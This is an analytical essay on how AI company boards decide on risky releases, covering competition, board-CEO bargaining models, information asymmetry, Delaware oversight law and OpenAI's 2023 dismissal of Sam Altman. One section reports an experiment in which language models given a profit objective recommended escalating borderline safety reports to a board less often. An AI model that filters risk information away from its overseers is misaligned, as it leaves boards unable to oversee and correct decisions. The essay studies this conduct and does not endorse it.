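The argument from competition is probably the most persuasive to a director who cares about safety. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's prospectus does not commit it to "pacing the frontier", or slowing the most advanced development, unless the rest of the industry does too. The company also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. Customers notice which company is ahead. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to unpopular models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra.

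Suppose a board thinks that releasing a model carries a 2% chance of disaster, and that there is a 90% chance a rival will release an equally dangerous one within weeks. If a second release would add no further risk, waiting lowers the chance of disaster only from 2% to 1.8%, and the company bears the whole commercial cost. Directors who cared only about the public could still vote to release, especially if they expected to handle problems better than the rival would.

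This calculation is weak because a second dangerous model may add to the danger, and a public refusal might persuade a regulator or the rival to stop. It is also circular when both boards use it, since each treats the other's release as inevitable. A single board can't fix that by being sincere. Sarah Kreps described a related pressure to the Associated Press, asking whether Anthropic and OpenAI would rethink their guardrails as they compete with open Chinese models that will probably answer almost anything.

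### How a successful chief executive wins a friendlier board

*Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) uses a bargaining model to explain how boards can supervise chief executives who help choose their members. In the model, directors observe the company's performance and revise their estimate of the chief executive's ability. If they expect a successor to do better, they replace the chief executive. Otherwise the two sides negotiate, openly or tacitly, over who will fill vacancies on the board. The chief executive wants directors who dislike monitoring, because they are less likely to discover a reason for dismissal. The new board then decides how closely to monitor the chief executive.

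A simplified example with invented numbers shows why successful chief executives get weaker boards. A replacement is worth 100 to the company. An ordinary chief executive is equally likely to be worth 120 or 80, so directors who don't investigate expect 100. Directors who investigate can keep a chief executive worth 120 and replace one worth 80, so they expect the average of 120 and 100, which is 110, or 10 more than directors who don't investigate.

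A star will turn out to be worth either 160 or 120. Both beat the replacement, so nothing the directors could learn about the star's ability would lead them to dismiss the star, and watching is worth nothing. If the star threatens to leave unless a friend gets the next seat, the directors give up the seat, because they lose nothing by doing so and would lose an expected 40 if the star left. In the full model, the value of watching also shrinks as the chief executive's reputation grows, but gradually.

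The directors in this example act sensibly, and the result may be fine for shareholders. It is much worse for a safety mission, because the directors consider only the chief executive's ability to run the business. A brilliant chief executive might still conceal a dangerous test result, and a watchful board would then be very valuable. Directors who judge the chief executive by revenue will tend to give up their independence just when the company's models are most capable and most in demand.

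Research on ordinary companies partly supports the model. *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2001), a survey of earlier studies, found that boards appear to change with the chief executive's bargaining power. It also found that board composition is related to decisions about replacing chief executives but not to company performance. *How do Independent Boards Affect Shareholder Value?* (Celentano, 2020) estimated a similar model and found that most of the gains from bargaining went to chief executives' pay. This fits the idea that chief executives bargain from strength, though it also suggests that they take much of their gains in money.

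AI itself may shift more power from boards to chief executives. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026), a theoretical paper, models a chief executive who can get private advice from an AI system. The chief executive then needs the directors' advice less and has less reason to share information with them. In the model, companies respond by making boards less independent so that the chief executive will confide in them again, and the chief executive becomes harder to dismiss. Giving the directors AI as well helps, but it does not restore efficient monitoring in the model.

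Written rules set out part of the negotiation over vacancies at Anthropic. The Associated Press reports that the Trust nominates the seventh director, who could break a tie, but that the appointment needs the consent of a committee the founders are expected to control. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reports in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that, before the listing, the chief executive broke ties, including any caused by an empty seat. That rule gave Dario Amodei something to gain from a slow search, whether or not he ever wanted one. One of the Trust's four seats was empty in October 2026. At OpenAI, Altman sits on the nonprofit board that appoints the commercial company's directors.

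The model fits the rest of Anthropic's board less well. The Trust can fill its other three seats without the founders' consent, so a successful chief executive has to win over the trustees, who own no shares.

### Self-interest and threats

Critics of AI boards often merge two claims. One is that directors approve risky products out of self-interest, because they own shares, want to keep their seats or have outside investments that would benefit, a concern critics have raised about OpenAI's directors. The other is that sincere directors face threats they cannot withstand. Even a board whose members all put safety above money could approve a risky product because the alternative looks worse to them.

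If directors want to delay a model for six months but believe that half of the researchers would then leave for a less careful company, they may be right by their own standards to give up the delay. Otherwise, they would expect the model to be released anyway, with weaker safeguards and without their influence. Directors could make this choice without greed or bad faith, and taking away their shares would not change it.

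The two problems need different remedies. Anthropic's trustees receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and no shares, according to Weinberg, a reporter at The Information. This pay gives them no financial interest in the share price, though it may leave them wanting to keep the job. It does not stop investors or engineers from leaving. Protection against those threats would require cash reserves, several suppliers, staff who would stay through a delay, or rules that also bind competitors.

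Directors' votes could help show whether self-interest or constraint explains why a board gives in to pressure. If, in the same vote, directors with stakes give in and those without them do not, self-interest is the better explanation. If both groups give in, constraint is more likely. Threats can also be bluffs, so a board may give in when the company was never in danger.

### When companies do give up revenue

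Companies sometimes turn down money, which this view does not easily explain. According to the blog post *Two Anthropics* (2026), Anthropic refused to relax its restrictions on military uses of Claude, which led to a contracting dispute and a court fight with the US Department of Defense. In March 2026, a federal judge issued a temporary injunction against the department. Mowshowitz (2026) often criticizes the company in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* but credits it with doing things he appreciates "at substantial cost".

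The usual reply is that the company recovers the cost of such acts, because a reputation for principle attracts customers and researchers, and voluntary safeguards may head off stricter laws. *Two Anthropics* applies a version of this argument to the similar safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The three companies may have been responding to the same regulatory pressure, although Anthropic's supporters credit its example.

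The reply works better for published safety policies than for the military dispute. A company that wanted good relations with regulators would be unlikely to fight the Pentagon, so the regulatory motive is weak there. The reputational motive is more plausible, but if supporters of the incentive explanation invoke it after every sacrifice, their view becomes impossible to disprove. They should have to show that the company could foresee a benefit about as large as the loss. The dispute is fairly good evidence that Anthropic will accept some losses for its principles. It is weaker evidence about the company's board, because executives run such negotiations.

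According to *Two Anthropics*, Dario Amodei himself has said that Anthropic struggles to balance its safety mission with commercial pressure. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic used its prospectus to play down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, it did this while asking investors for money, as the incentive explanation would predict.

### Where restraint should stop

On this view, boards will show restraint when it costs the company little money, and give it up when they risk losing capital or staff. They would approve short delays, extra tests and limits on products that few customers want. They would respond to the same evidence of danger with less caution when the model is worth $20 billion a year than when it is worth $50 million. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) proposes that investors check whether the authority to pause a release remains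 in place after a missed revenue target, which would also be a good test of the board.

If incentives guide boards, then boards should loosen their commitments shortly before a funding round or a public offering, or soon after a rival loosens its own. Caution is easier for Anthropic while it has $131 billion in cash than it will be when its largest computing bills fall due. If its board is strict now and lenient then, with no change in the evidence about danger, that would match the prediction.

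The explanation would be hard to defend if a board held back a very lucrative model for safety reasons and kept doing so after investors sold their shares and prominent researchers resigned, even though it expected no comparable benefit.

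## The case that boards are limited by what they are told

A board that approves a dangerous model may have weighed the danger and preferred the money, or it may never have heard about the danger. The mission and incentive explanations both address how directors choose once they have the facts. According to the information explanation, a board's decision depends mostly on which facts reach the directors, and executives control most of that. Two boards with the same values and need for money could decide differently because only one of them saw a test result.

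### How little part-time directors can see

Economists call it information asymmetry when executives know things about the company that its directors do not. An executive at an AI company can read a test result on the day it arrives and question the people who ran the test. An outside director usually gets papers before a meeting, and executives choose most of what goes into them. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) argues that part-time directors therefore need support from "an independent ally in the company".

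A board can miss serious warnings even when nobody lies. Suppose a researcher's concern has to pass through a team leader, the head of safety, the chief executive and the chair of a board committee, and each passes on 80% of what they hear because the rest seems minor or already fixed. About 41% of concerns (0.8⁴) would then reach the full board. If researchers raised ten serious concerns in a year, the directors would hear about roughly four and have no obvious way to find out about the other six.

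Schuett and colleagues have in mind an ally such as an internal audit team or an ethics board, which could report to the directors without going through the chief executive. An ethics board could also take reports from whistleblowers, such as an engineer who finds a severe flaw and whose boss threatens to fire anyone who mentions it. This works only if employees trust the ethics board and the company keeps it informed. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first.

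### Why a chief executive may tell a strict board less

Directors both advise the chief executive and supervise them. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) uses a mathematical model to show how these two jobs can conflict. In the model, the company has to choose a project, and the chief executive often has information that the directors need in order to apply their own expertise. Sharing it gets the chief executive better advice, but it also makes the directors more likely to impose their own choice, and the chief executive values being in charge. An independent board is more willing to overrule the chief executive, so sharing information with it is riskier for them.

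In the model, the chief executive shares the information if

A ≥ I × s × (b − s)

Here A is how much the advice improves, I is the board's independence on a scale from 0 to 1, s is the uncertainty that remains even after good advice, and b is the value the chief executive puts on control. I × s is how much more likely the board is to take over the decision once it has the information. If the board takes over, the chief executive loses control but gains from a better-informed choice, for a net loss of b − s. If the chief executive values control enough, there is a threshold of board independence below which the chief executive always shares the information and above which he or she never does.

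As an invented example, suppose the chief executive gains 4 from the board's better advice and loses 20 if the board takes over the decision. Informing a lenient board makes a takeover 10 percentage points more likely. That is an expected loss of 2, less than the advice is worth, so the chief executive talks. With a strict board the increase is 30 points and the expected loss is 6, so the chief executive keeps quiet.

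Shareholders may therefore do better with a friendlier board than with the strictest one. Adams and Ferreira also find that if the chief executive is very often the only one with the information, shareholders will always choose a board that the chief executive is willing to talk to. This would be a problem for AI companies that rely on independent directors to protect a mission, since the directors' independence could keep them from getting the information they need.

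However, a friendlier board probably wouldn't be enough to ensure that directors hear about safety problems. The chief executive in the model shares information because the directors' advice is useful. A chief executive who has just received an alarming test result and wants to launch anyway may not want any advice about it. A is then close to zero, and even a friendly board will hear nothing. Boards need a right to receive safety reports that does not depend on the chief executive's goodwill. Adams and Ferreira also point out that it would be difficult to test their model's implications for how much managers tell their boards.

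Adams and Ferreira argue that directors can't simply punish a chief executive who keeps quiet, because directors spend so little time at the company that they may not know what information they need. Sometimes the chief executive has nothing to report, so a board that punished every silence would also punish honest executives.

### What a board can infer from silence

Directors can learn a lot from silence if they know that a report exists. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains why with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller can stay silent but is not allowed to lie, and buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. A seller with 100 apples would say so, because buyers would pay more. Buyers therefore take silence to mean 99 or fewer, which gives a seller with 99 a reason to speak up. This reasoning repeats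 until only a seller with an empty box has nothing to gain by speaking.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman and a buyer. A buyer who can tell that the salesman is withholding something assumes it is very bad, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Similarly, directors who know that the safety team has finished its tests, but find nothing about them in the board papers, should assume the worst and hold the release until they see the results.

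Milgrom acknowledged that this result depends on whether the buyer can check a statement like "I have reported everything I know." *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offered two theories of why managers withhold information even when publishing it would not hurt the company's earnings. Smith explains the better-known one in a Stanford lecture, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. If managers sometimes have no information and can't prove it, those with bad news can keep quiet and pass for those with no news.

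Suppose 5% of models are dangerous, every finished report correctly shows whether its model is, and executives pass on every good report and hide every bad one. If the directors know a report exists but don't receive it, the model must be dangerous. If only half of models get a report, the directors hear nothing about 525 of every 1,000 models, because 500 have no report and executives hid bad reports on the other 25. Of the 500 without reports, 25 are also dangerous, so the risk for a model the directors hear nothing about is 50 in 525, or about 9.5%. If only one model in ten gets a report, hearing nothing raises the risk from 5% to about 5.5%, which a board would hardly notice.

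Smith thinks Dye's theory fits drug trials fairly well, because outsiders can't predict when the results will arrive. It fits earnings forecasts less well, because managers must know something about their own earnings. Safety tests at an AI company seem closer to drug trials. Directors may not know how many tests the staff planned or which ones have finished, and if the company discovers an incident late, executives may have nothing to report until then.

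Even an honest list of results can mislead a busy board. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer has time to take in only a few of the salesman's facts, so the salesman presents the most favourable ones. A sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst fact presented. Directors who see five reassuring results out of forty should assume the same about the other thirty-five. This keeps them from being too optimistic on average, but they still won't know if one of the results they didn't see was a disaster.

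A board could improve its position with little effort by requiring staff to list every planned safety test before it starts. The directors would then know which results to expect and would have reason to be suspicious if one were missing. Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news even when they could hide it, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear being sued.

### The legal duty to monitor central risks

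In the 1996 *Caremark* case, a Delaware court ruled that boards of Delaware companies must try in good faith to make sure that important information reaches them. The state's Supreme Court later confirmed that directors breach their duty of loyalty if they set up no reporting system, or set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Strine (2019) applied this rule to Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose products caused an outbreak of the bacterium listeria that killed three people. According to the stockholder's complaint, managers knew of five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014, but the board's minutes showed no discussion of them. In September 2014, an executive told the directors that a recent sanitation audit had gone well. On 19 February 2015, six days after Texas officials reported more positive tests to the company, the board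 met and again did not discuss listeria. The company issued its first recall four days later.

Blue Bell's directors replied that the company had safety manuals, that regulators inspected its factories, and that managers regularly told the board about operations. The court did not think this was enough, because the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it, even though food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made little except ice cream. The court did not find the directors liable, but it allowed the case to continue.

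The duty is fairly easy to meet because directors only have to try to set up a reasonable system, and it does not have to work well. Boeing's directors benefited from this in August 2026, when a Delaware court dismissed a claim over the panel that blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight in January 2024. Yim, Cohen and colleagues explain in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* that Boeing's board had two committees overseeing safety risks and discussed airplane safety at every meeting. The plaintiffs argued that the reports to the board contained dozens of warnings. The court replied that such reports could show the system was working, and that how directors respond to them is a business judgment.

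Yim and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 case about Regions Bank. The court saw that board as having deliberately delayed ending illegal practices while the bank worked out how to replace the revenue, and it let the claim proceed. Few such claims reach trial. CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that the July 2025 trial of an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers was perhaps the first *Caremark* trial to involve a director of a public company.

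*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reported in May that no Delaware court had yet decided an oversight claim about AI risk. Model safety is probably as central to OpenAI and Anthropic as food safety was to Blue Bell. But both companies have board-level safety committees, so a stockholder would struggle to argue that their boards had made no effort to oversee it. A plaintiff might also have to show that the directors ignored illegal conduct, and a model can be dangerous even when no one has broken the law. The duty therefore gives boards a good reason to arrange for reports but leaves them a lot of freedom in how they respond.

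### How a warning separates one board from another

A simple calculation shows why it matters so much whether a warning reached the board. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being harmful. If the company releases it, the company gains 10 if the model is safe, and the public loses 300 if it is harmful. If the company holds it back, neither gains or loses anything. The board counts the company's gain in full and multiplies the public's loss by a weight w, which is 0 if the board does not care about the public and 1 if it cares about a loss to the public as much as an equal gain to the company.

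Without a test, the board expects to gain 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 from a release and to lose 0.05 × 300 × w = 15w. It holds the model back only if 15w is greater than 9.5, which means w is above about 0.63.

Now suppose the board first sees a test that is right 90% of the time for both safe and harmful models. The test flags 90% of harmful models and 10% of safe ones, and these two groups make up 4.5% and 9.5% of all models. It therefore flags 14% of all models, and the chance that a flagged model is harmful is 4.5 / 14, or about 32%. Releasing a flagged model has an expected gain of 0.68 × 10 = 6.8 and an expected loss of 0.32 × 300 × w, or about 96w, so the board holds it back if w is above about 0.07.

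After an all-clear, the chance of harm falls to about 0.6%, and every board releases the model.

| Weight on public harm | No test | After an all-clear | After an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.07 | Release | Release | Release |
| 0.07 to 0.63 | Release | Release | Hold |
| Above 0.63 | Hold | Release | Hold |

The value of information is how much better a decision-maker expects to do by learning something first. It is zero if no possible answer would change the choice, so the test is worth nothing to a board with a weight below 0.07. Without the test, a board with a weight of 0.3 would release the model and expect 9.5 − 4.5 = 5. With the test, it would release only after an all-clear and expect 8.1, so the test is worth 8.1 − 5 = 3.1.

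Without a test, a board with a weight of 0.6 behaves exactly like one with a weight of 0. An outsider who sees both boards release a harmful model can't tell that one of them would have stopped the release if it had known more. For boards with weights between 0.07 and 0.63, an outsider can distinguish the information explanation from the mission and incentive explanations only in cases where a warning reached the directors.

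Hidden alarms have a similar effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that staff ran the test, and executives pass on every all-clear but hide every alarm. A board that hears nothing should put the chance of harm at about 8%, and it will hold the model back only if w is above about 0.37. A board with a w of 0.3 would stop the release if it heard the alarm, but it goes ahead when executives hide the alarm.

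Holding a model back after an alarm is only weak evidence of a strong mission, since a board would do so even if it gave the public's losses a tenth of their full weight. If a safe release gains 100 instead of 10, the weight above which the board holds the model back after an alarm rises from 0.07 to 0.70, so a warning about a very lucrative model is a better test.

These thresholds depend on the invented numbers, and real directors rarely know the chance of harm or how reliable a test is. They may also disagree about whether a report counts as an alarm. Still, anyone judging a board's decision should first find out what warnings existed and which ones the directors had seen.

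### When an AI system decides what the board sees

Companies can now ask AI systems to read internal reports and decide which ones need the board's attention. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, September 2026) tested what happens when such a system also has instructions to maximise profit. Eight language models from different developers played a financial assistant that reported to the finance chief and board of a fictional cleaning products company.

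Each model read one of three documents. The first showed workplace accidents rising from one to two to four over three quarters. The second showed that near-misses were several times as common on the night shift. The third was about a chemical on the boundary between two hazard categories. In every document, an expert inside the company gave a reassuring interpretation. The models had to judge how serious the problem was and whether the board should hear about it.

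In the experiment, So compared three versions of the instructions. The first gave the model no business objective. The second told it that its main objective was to maximise profitability, and that its managers would judge it on whether it avoided both reporting routine matters and missing serious ones. The third also described the costs of both mistakes. Each combination was run 50 times, for a total of 3,600 trials.

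The models recommended telling the board about these borderline reports in 74.4% of trials without a business objective and 60.5% with the profit objective. The rate was 66.0% when the instructions also spelled out the costs. The models also accepted the expert's reassurance 6.8 percentage points more often with the profit objective. They mentioned the risk in their written reasoning more than 99% of the time under every version of the instructions, so the profit objective did not make them overlook it.

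In a follow-up with four models, So removed the warning about reporting too much and tried other objectives. The profit objective still made the models more likely to dismiss a risk, by 8.3 points, and an objective to maximise growth raised the likelihood by 9.7 points. Combining profit with safety raised it by 6.4 points, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, while safety alone made almost no difference. Public benefit companies therefore have reason to be careful, because an AI system told to balance profit and safety, as their directors must do, may still filter reports more like a system told to maximise profit than they expect.

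The effect varied widely between models. OpenAI's o4-mini became about 21 points more likely to dismiss a risk, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. All eight models are well behind the best models of late 2026. In a small additional test, So had o4-mini reason for longer and the effect fell from about 20 points to 3, so newer systems may do better.

The experiment has other limits. The company was fictional, each trial involved a single document, and no manager or director could ask a follow-up question. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, so a lower reporting rate is not necessarily a mistake. When the danger was clear, So reports, every model alerted the board whatever its instructions. Other AI systems scored the answers, though they agreed with human reviewers about as well as the reviewers agreed with each other. The experiment did not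 test human managers on the same documents, so it can't show whether an AI filter is worse than an executive with a bonus at stake. It does show that an objective set for one purpose can reduce what a board hears, even if nobody intends to hide anything.

### Directors who choose not to ask

Critics can reply that directors can ask questions, and that a board that stays ignorant for years has probably chosen to. If so, its ignorance results from its incentives. The calculation about the test partly supports this, because a board that would release the model regardless of the result has no reason to pay for the test.

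Such a board may even pay to avoid the test. Suppose the company faces an extra penalty of 10 if it releases a model after an alarm and the model then causes harm, because a court will see the report. A board with a weight of zero would still release the model after an alarm. Alarms about harmful models occur 4.5% of the time, so the test would add an expected penalty of 0.45 without changing the board's decision.

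Delaware law removes only some of this temptation, by making it a breach of duty to have no reporting system. Boeing's directors were at less legal risk because they received regular reports, but the Regions Bank directors were at more risk because they knew about specific illegal practices and delayed acting. A director who mainly wanted protection might therefore welcome general safety updates and avoid asking for details.

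But many questions go unasked for innocent reasons. A director can't ask about a dangerous ability that nobody on the board has imagined. Even a direct question may get a misleading answer. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 said he had not been consistently candid with them. It is unfair to judge directors who asked and got a poor answer as if they had preferred not to know.

The best evidence of whether a board chose to remain ignorant is how it responded to easy ways of learning more. Directors can require a list of planned tests, meet the safety staff without the chief executive present, and follow up when a regular report stops arriving. They can do all of this without knowing in advance what the danger is. A board that rejected such steps without a good reason has a weak excuse for not knowing.

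Executives' incentives can also affect what boards are told. An executive who withholds a report from the board to protect a launch may be acting for money, but money does not explain the inaction of directors who never see the report. Letting safety staff report directly to the board might prevent this.

If boards' decisions depend mostly on what they are told, a board that gains a new line of information should delay or change more releases, even if its mission and the company's need for money stay the same. This explanation would be doubtful if directors kept approving dangerous releases after clear warnings, or repeatedly refused easy chances to find out more.

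## Why OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and why it was reversed

On 16 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Five days later they agreed to take him back, and three of the four left the board. Outsiders know more about this decision than about any other by an AI company's board because most of the people involved later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. A court dismissed the suit as filed too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The testimony lets readers work out roughly what each director knew before the vote and how much of that was first-hand.

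### How the board shrank to six

The board had nine members early in 2023 and six by the autumn. Three of the six worked at the company: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were unpaid outsiders. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer website Quora, Helen Toner worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur. *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, reports that the directors clashed with Altman over who should fill the three empty seats.

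Sutskever told Musk's lawyers under oath in October 2025 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He had waited because removal did not seem feasible while most directors were clearly friendly with Altman. After ChatGPT's success, Altman was well placed to fill the board's vacancies with friendlier directors, as Hermalin and Weisbach's model would predict. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, thinks Altman made an extraordinary mistake by letting three allies leave without replacing them.

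### What reached the directors before autumn 2023

Toner learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. She first said so publicly in a 2024 podcast interview, described in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), and repeated it in video testimony at the trial in May 2026. She was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). This is good first-hand evidence that nobody told her, but weaker evidence that Altman was hiding anything, because staff inside OpenAI thought of ChatGPT as a low-key research preview and developers had been able to use its underlying model since March 2022.

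One of the more serious allegations against Altman concerns safety approvals. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a staff panel that reviewed products before release. According to *The Optimist*, by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, as summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This account is second-hand. Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* says Hagey relied on dozens of interviews with insiders. In her podcast interview, Toner said more generally that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

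Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India, through its Bing search engine, before the DSB had reviewed it. Hagey reports that Altman did not tell the directors. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, described the test at the trial, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think this model was a huge risk, but she wanted the company to follow its safety procedures reliably before its models became more powerful. It is less clear whether Altman allowed the test or only failed to disclose it. Mowshowitz, summarising Hagey, writes that he allowed it, while *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* mentions only his silence. His silence is easier to excuse if he learned of the breach late.

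Directors also learned that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million investment fund. Altman said that he did not benefit from it and that the arrangement was temporary and made for tax reasons. Toner complained that he had presented himself to the board as a director with no financial interest in the company. Nobody disputes that he owned the fund, but they disagree about whether he should have told the board. OpenAI ended his ownership in 2024.

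The board did not act on any of this at the time. Toner said that Altman could always offer an innocuous explanation, which might well have been true for any one incident. She and her colleagues saw a pattern only after several incidents.

### The memo and the misquoted director

By Toner's account, the dismissal began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, also had concerns. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that she gave Altman a written list of complaints in September 2022, including that "constant panic" was causing chaos and turnover. She later testified that her criticism was entirely about management. Her main worry, quoted in *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026), was that Altman would tell one person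 one thing and another person the opposite.

After several conversations, the independent directors asked Sutskever for screenshots. He thinks the request most likely came from D'Angelo. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to the three independent directors, using an email designed to disappear. He also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

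Some of the Altman memo came from Sutskever's own experience. He said Altman had told him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. But most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and several accusations came only from her. One was that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Murati told Sutskever she had heard this from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. He named other people the directors might want to question, but he does not remember the directors discussing whether to do so. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the witnesses himself, he said it had not occurred to him.

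The memo's most important safety claim concerned GPT-4 Turbo. Murati has since testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the DSB. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she asked Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and that his account did not match Altman's. She made sure the model went through the DSB anyway. Her testimony is sworn and first-hand, and it contradicts a claim by Musk's lawyers, reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. In November 2023, Sutskever had only Murati's word. He said in his deposition that he had thought he knew what had happened, and had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

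The directors could investigate one accusation against Altman without help from any executive. In October 2023, Toner co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's caution. Altman complained that the paper could harm OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. The objection was defensible. Sutskever also thought the article was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and at one point supported removing her. But Altman also told some directors that McCauley had said "Helen's obviously got to go", according to Bloomberg News' *OpenAI's Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023). When the other directors asked McCauley, she denied saying it.

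The table gives the best evidence for each accusation and when it reached the board.

| Accusation | When directors learned of it | Who had direct knowledge | Public source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman did not tell the board about ChatGPT's launch | November 2022 | Toner and McCauley | Toner's 2024 interview; both directors' 2026 testimony |
| He overstated the DSB's approvals for GPT-4 | After winter 2022; exact date not public | Toner and the DSB's members | Hagey's book; Toner's interview in general terms |
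| He did not disclose Microsoft's test in India | Date not public | DSB staff for the test, directors for his silence | Hagey's book; Campbell's 2026 testimony on the test |
| He did not disclose that he owned the Startup Fund | Date not public | The directors | Toner's interview; Hagey's book |
| He misquoted McCauley | October or November 2023 | McCauley and the directors he spoke to | News reports in 2023; McCauley's 2026 testimony |
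| He misstated legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo | Autumn 2023, from the memo | Murati and Kwon | Sutskever's 2025 deposition; Murati's 2026 testimony |

### Altman's version

Altman denies that the board dismissed him for lying. Testifying in the OpenAI trial, he called the problem miscommunication and a breakdown in trust (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that he told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board", and said he felt bad about the misunderstandings. He also testified that the dismissal had blindsided him and that the directors had hardly explained it (Quartz, 2026).

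OpenAI told Bloomberg News in 2023 that the story about McCauley "significantly differs from Sam's recollection". It also argued that Altman must be an effective leader, since the whole senior team had asked for his return. But Bloomberg News reports that Altman privately offered to apologise in public for misrepresenting directors' views. The offer is hard to reconcile with a complete denial, though people sometimes apologise to end a dispute.

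Misunderstanding could plausibly explain some of the accusations, especially the one about ChatGPT. It explains the full set less well, because the complaints came from people in different positions and two directors could compare accounts of McCauley's supposed remark. Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley all criticised Altman's honesty in sworn testimony. Murati now runs a competitor, but Sutskever had a financial reason to protect OpenAI. His stake was worth about $7 billion in May 2026, according to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* (2026), and he believed that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

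### From the vote to the staff letter

The four directors voted to dismiss Altman during a fifteen-minute video call on Thursday 16 November. They moved quickly and in secret because they feared he would rally his allies if he heard of the plan. They did not warn Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion to OpenAI.

Altman learned of his dismissal around noon on Friday, on a video call from a Las Vegas hotel. The board also removed Brockman as a director, and he quit the company the same day. The board said publicly, without giving examples, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. OpenAI's outside lawyer had advised the directors to limit what they said in public, and according to Hagey, they also wanted to protect Murati, their new interim chief executive.

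That afternoon, about fifteen executives demanded an explanation. The directors replied that Altman had lied to them but that, for legal reasons, they could not elaborate. Kwon said it could not be the directors' duty to let the company die. Toner answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. In his deposition, Sutskever recalled her putting it more directly, and said his own answer at the time was "definitely 'No'". McCauley testified that she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

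By Saturday morning, customers were considering other suppliers and Google was trying to hire OpenAI's researchers. D'Angelo and McCauley phoned Altman and asked him to help calm things down. Murati joined his supporters at his house and told the board she could not go on as interim chief executive.

The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend. Sutskever testified that Toner told the board about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, though he did not know which company had approached the other. The directors then held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he remembered the other directors as much more supportive, especially Toner. The talks ended almost immediately because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board: Ilya's Testimony*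 that Toner disputes Sutskever's account.

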